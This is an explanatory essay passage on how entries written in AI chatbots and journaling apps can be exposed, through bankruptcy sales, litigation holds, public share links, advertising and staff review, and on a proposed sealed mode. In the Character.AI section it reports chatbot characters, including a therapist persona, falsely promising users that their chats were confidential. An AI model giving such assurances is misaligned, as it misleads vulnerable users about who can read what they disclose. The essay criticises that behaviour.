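A US pharmacist who hears about the antidepressant generally has a legal duty to keep it confidential, but the company that stores the entry, along with months of other entries about Sam, usually does not. The company sets its own terms in a privacy policy, and it may later go bankrupt, face a lawsuit or start selling ads. The writer can also publish an entry by mistake.

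### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters, some of them posing as therapists or doctors. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, when it had 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell all or nearly all of its assets, which included its users' chats.

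Users had some reason to think their chats couldn't be sold. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) quotes the company's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information as part of a sale of the business. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous". The company last updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

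When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbots gave much firmer assurances, describing themselves as a "safe, confidential space" and saying they would share nothing without the users' permission. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a therapist character that promised a tester that anything they shared would stay between the two of them, a promise only the company could have kept.

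US bankruptcy law gives a written privacy policy some force. If the policy forbids passing personal information to an outside buyer, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise it, and then decide whether the sale would break other laws, before the company can sell that information. A clause that allows transfers in a sale can therefore undo much of what "we do not sell" seems to promise. In this case, the judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging, Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

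On 23 November, forty-two attorneys general objected to the terms of the sale. The plan covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each history came with a user profile and data such as an IP address. For users whom Character.AI had flagged, it also came with a risk score, another sensitive record that the company had created by trying to identify risky conversations.

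The attorneys general complained that the buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. They also objected to the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose it on 14 November, and the sale contract named no parent company or investors. A New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, later turned out to be behind the bid. The Justice Department office and the ombudsman then dropped their objections to the company's status as lead bidder.

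Smirks and Pangs opened at $10 million and won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million licence that covers some of the technology but not the chat histories.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. It also says that accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer, which was one of the attorneys general's main demands. This exclusion presumably depends on the age the company has on record, so the data of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult might still transfer.

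As of 5 December 2026, the judge hasn't decided whether to approve the sale. The hearing is on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. Users can still export their data, and those who don't want a new owner to have their chats can delete their accounts before the sale closes.

People disagree about what the new owner would owe users. Sydney Saubestre, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for an incentive. The attorneys general read the proposed terms as leaving the buyer free of the old policy from the start. A judge can settle this by attaching conditions to the sale. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the nonprofit that bought it agreed to honour the existing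 privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

Saubestre would go further and require users to opt in before a company transfers their data. This would be a good rule for journals. Someone who stopped writing two years ago gains nothing when a stranger acquires their entries. Active users benefit from a sale that keeps the service open, and most would probably opt in. The rule would need a long export period, though, or people who missed an email could lose years of writing.

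### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organisations joined the litigation. They suspected that the chats people deleted were especially likely to contain evidence of infringement. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output it would normally have deleted (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

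None of the people who wrote those chats were parties to the case. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as most developers who used OpenAI's models through its API. A small journaling app might therefore have promised to delete its users' entries while OpenAI was required to keep them. Enterprise and education customers were exempt, and the order didn't affect developers with a "zero data retention" agreement because OpenAI never stored their text.

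Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* quotes the preservation duty as covering all "output log data that would otherwise be deleted". As worded, that included temporary chats. Someone who used a temporary chat for the sample entry in June 2025 and expected it to be deleted within 30 days could have been wrong, through no fault of their own or OpenAI's.

OpenAI appealed. It kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025 under a deal with the news outlets. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts.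 In October 2025, it was still holding some data from April to September.

The dispute then moved to chats that nobody had deleted. The news organisations asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, but later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million chats. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). He held that she had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). The reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order restricting use of the material all counted in favour of her order.

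OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample contains at most about one in 500. The risk to any single entry is small, and 21 words about "Sam" would identify nobody once separated from the account. But Saubestre points out that detailed conversations over several months can identify a person even without a name, so a writer who keeps a year of entries in one conversation would be easier to recognise.

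In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, including chat logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A company being sued can face complaints from users if it keeps their chats and from its opponents if it deletes them.

For most people, though, the lawyer most likely to read their journal is the opposing lawyer in their own case. If the writer and Sam divorced and argued over custody of a child, Sam's lawyer could ask for entries about the lapse in medication. A paper diary carries the same risk, but it doesn't contain an assistant's opinions about the writer's state of mind. Once a lawsuit is likely, the writer can't safely delete relevant entries, because that can count as destroying evidence.

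### Publishing an entry by mistake

In April 2025, Meta launched an app for its assistant, Meta AI, with a public feed called Discover. By June, reporters were finding posts in it about people's illnesses, legal troubles and family problems, some under usernames that could be traced to the person's social media profile. Meta replied, correctly, that chats were private unless a user chose to post them, which required tapping "Share" and then "Post". But some users evidently hadn't understood that this would make their chats public, since people don't usually ask for medical advice in front of strangers. Meta then added a warning that posts were public.

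ChatGPT had a similar problem a few weeks later. Users could create a link to a chat and tick a box that let search engines find it. Fast Company found about 4,500 shared chats in Google's results, some of them about mental health. OpenAI withdrew the option almost at once and said it had created too many opportunities for accidental sharing. In August 2025, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, in search results. Grok's users had only pressed "Share", without a warning that the page could become searchable.

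The sample entry could be exposed this way if the writer sent a friend a link to the chat and asked, "Was I unreasonable?" The link would open the whole conversation, including the part about the antidepressant. Removing the page from Google later wouldn't delete any copies other people had made.

A confirmation box helps, but the ChatGPT case shows that people tick boxes without understanding what they are agreeing to. An AI journal doesn't need public links. If the writer wants a friend's opinion, the app can let them copy the passage about the fight and show them exactly what they are about to send.

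### Entries and advertising

BetterHelp, an online therapy company, asked new customers about their mental health and told them their answers would stay private. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of giving customers' email addresses and some information from their answers to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising.

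Facebook could tell from a list of BetterHelp customers' email addresses that the people on it had probably sought help, without seeing any therapy transcripts. An AI journal for people with depression could reveal just as much through its customer list, even if it encrypted every entry.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. It gave users no way to opt out, but the policy didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta promised not to base ads on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, which should protect the sentence about the antidepressant. A fight with a partner isn't on the list, so the writer might start to see ads for couples' retreats or one-bedroom flats, perhaps on a tablet that Sam also uses.

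OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. Christakis (2026) reports in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that OpenAI turned ad personalisation on by default. If memory is also on, the system uses past chats and stored memories to choose ads. Before the test, OpenAI said it would not sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and would not place ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

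These are useful limits, but the last one only controls where an ad appears. By itself, it wouldn't stop a note about the antidepressant from affecting which ad appears beside a recipe. Even if the advertiser never learned about the note, the system would be using it to sell things when the writer had approved it only for advice. A journal should keep ads off the page and keep its entries and notes out of ad selection.

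### Staff and contractors

Christakis compared the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserve the right to let people read conversations. Only Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface. A chat that a reviewer has seen can remain on file for up to three years after the user deletes it.

Users can also agree to more than they realise. With at least two of the services, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply could allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user had chosen to keep chats out of it. A writer who clicked thumbs up on a kind reply to the sample entry could make the entry itself available for training.

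In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Users can't judge the risk without knowing which companies see readable text, and Christakis found that the providers disclose too little about this.

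### Which laws protect the entry

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It would normally protect the sample entry if someone wrote it in a chatbot that a clinic provides for its patients, but not if they wrote it in a journaling app from an app store.

Other US laws cover part of the gap. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers, as it did with BetterHelp, but such a case depends heavily on what the company promised. Washington State's My Health My Data Act is stronger. It requires a company to get consent before collecting health data it doesn't need for the service the person asked for, and a signed authorisation before selling any health data. People can also sue companies that violate it.

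None of these laws gives the entry the protection of a conversation with a therapist. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that generally prevents federal courts from forcing patients or licensed psychotherapists to reveal what they told each other in confidence during treatment. The privilege depends on that professional relationship, so it doesn't cover an intimate conversation with a friend or an unlicensed chatbot.

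The best-known ruling on chatbots and privilege, *United States v. Heppner* (2026), concerns legal advice. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to write roughly 30 documents on his possible defence, and later gave them to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that prosecutors could use them, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff also found that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect conversations and disclose them to others, including the authorities.

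The same day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in a civil case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff, a woman suing without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare. The judge refused to make her hand over that material, and treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom she had revealed her thoughts.

The two rulings are hard to reconcile, and neither binds other courts. But the Michigan decision rests on a rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit, and a diary entry about a fight isn't that kind of material. Heppner couldn't make his documents privileged by passing them to his lawyers, which suggests that the writer couldn't protect old entries by showing them to a therapist. The writer would have a better argument for privilege if a therapist had assigned the journal as part of treatment, since Rakoff left open whether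 Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed its use. It would be risky to rely on that argument until a court has tested it.

European law protects information according to its type rather than who holds it. Under the GDPR, a company may process special-category data, such as the fact about the antidepressant, only with explicit consent or on another listed ground. Sam's name might count too, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that a partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

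This gives a European writer more control over advertising and resale than most Americans have. It doesn't create a legal privilege, because one of the listed grounds allows processing necessary for legal claims.

### A sealed mode for intimate conversations

Christakis argues that warnings can't solve the problem. A company that tells people not to share anything sensitive, while it builds a product that invites them to, leaves them to deal with the consequences. His alternative is Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for subjects such as health and wellbeing. It would have six features:

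- no training on the conversations
- no advertising
- personalisation that stays inside the mode
- strict limits on retention
- as little human review as possible
- encryption and related techniques that restrict what the company can see

The last and most ambitious feature would prevent the company itself from reading stored entries. Companies already encrypt stored chats, but they usually hold the keys, so they can still open them. In a stronger design, only the user's device would hold the key. When the user wanted a reply, the model would read the text inside a protected part of a server that the company's staff couldn't inspect. Apple has used protected servers for some AI requests since 2024, so the idea is practical. Christakis doesn't prescribe a particular design.

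The table tests the proposal against each route. It assumes the stronger form of encryption.

| Route | What Sealed Mode would prevent | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy sale | A buyer reading the old entries | The new owner weakens the mode for later entries |
| Lawsuit against the company | The company handing over readable entries | A court orders it to stop deleting the encrypted copies |
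| The writer's own court case | Very little | A court orders the writer, who has the key, to produce entries |
| Accidental publication | Nothing, unless the mode also removes public links | The writer shares a screenshot |
| Advertising | Ads in the mode, and ads elsewhere based on its entries | Someone learns that the writer uses the mode |
| Staff review | Most reading by staff and contractors | The writer reports a reply and sends the text with it |

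The 2025 preservation order is good evidence that technical limits on storing data protect people better than a sincere deletion policy. OpenAI had promised to delete chats within 30 days, but a court overrode that promise. The company had no chats to preserve from customers with zero data retention.

Strict retention limits suit a single question about a rash better than a diary. A journaling app could keep entries for years if only the writer could decrypt them, but a writer who lost the key would lose the diary. Some people would rather accept the small chance that a court orders the company to hand over their entries.

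Sealed Mode would also make some safety measures harder. OpenAI's reviewers check a conversation before the company alerts a user's Trusted Contact, which they couldn't do if they couldn't read it. The assistant could still ask about suicide and show a helpline. This compromise is probably acceptable for adults who understand it before they start writing, but it's harder to defend for teenagers, whose parents may be relying on an alert.

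The "Health & Wellbeing" label could also cause trouble, because someone who has just had a fight may not think of it that way. In a general assistant, they would have to choose the mode before typing the first sentence. A dedicated journal avoids this by sealing everything. Christakis acknowledges that his recommendations still need testing. The tests should include public links, which his summary of the mode doesn't mention.

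### When the writer asks whether the journal is private

The Character.AI chatbot answered this question with a promise that suited the conversation but had little to do with the company's policy. A model can easily do this, because "Yes, this is a safe space" is what a kind listener would say. To answer correctly, it needs accurate information about the service it runs in, so the developer should put a short account of storage, staff access, ads and training in the model's instructions and update it whenever the policy changes.

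For an ordinary journal that shows no ads, the assistant could then say:

> "What you write here isn't completely private. The company stores it, and its staff can read some entries. A court could order the company to hand them over, and if another company buys this one, the new owner may get them too. Is there someone in particular you don't want to see this?"

The question at the end is there because the writer may not be thinking about courts. If the answer is "Sam", the useful advice is about the phone's lock, message previews and any account or tablet they share. If the writer is afraid of Sam, the assistant should be careful even with that advice, since changing a password can be risky.

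If the developer hasn't supplied the facts, the assistant should say that it doesn't know how the service handles entries and direct the writer to the privacy settings. It shouldn't guess based on how other services usually work. It also shouldn't recite every risk in this section to someone in distress. If a writer asks "Is this private?" just before mentioning suicide, the assistant should answer truthfully in one sentence and then focus fully on the writer.

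An honest answer will discourage some users, but Christakis warns that uncertainty about confidentiality already leads some to censor themselves and others to reveal too much. Given a clear answer, the writer might still record the argument in the app but put the secret about the antidepressant in a paper notebook. A court can't order a company to hand over that notebook, although Sam could find it.
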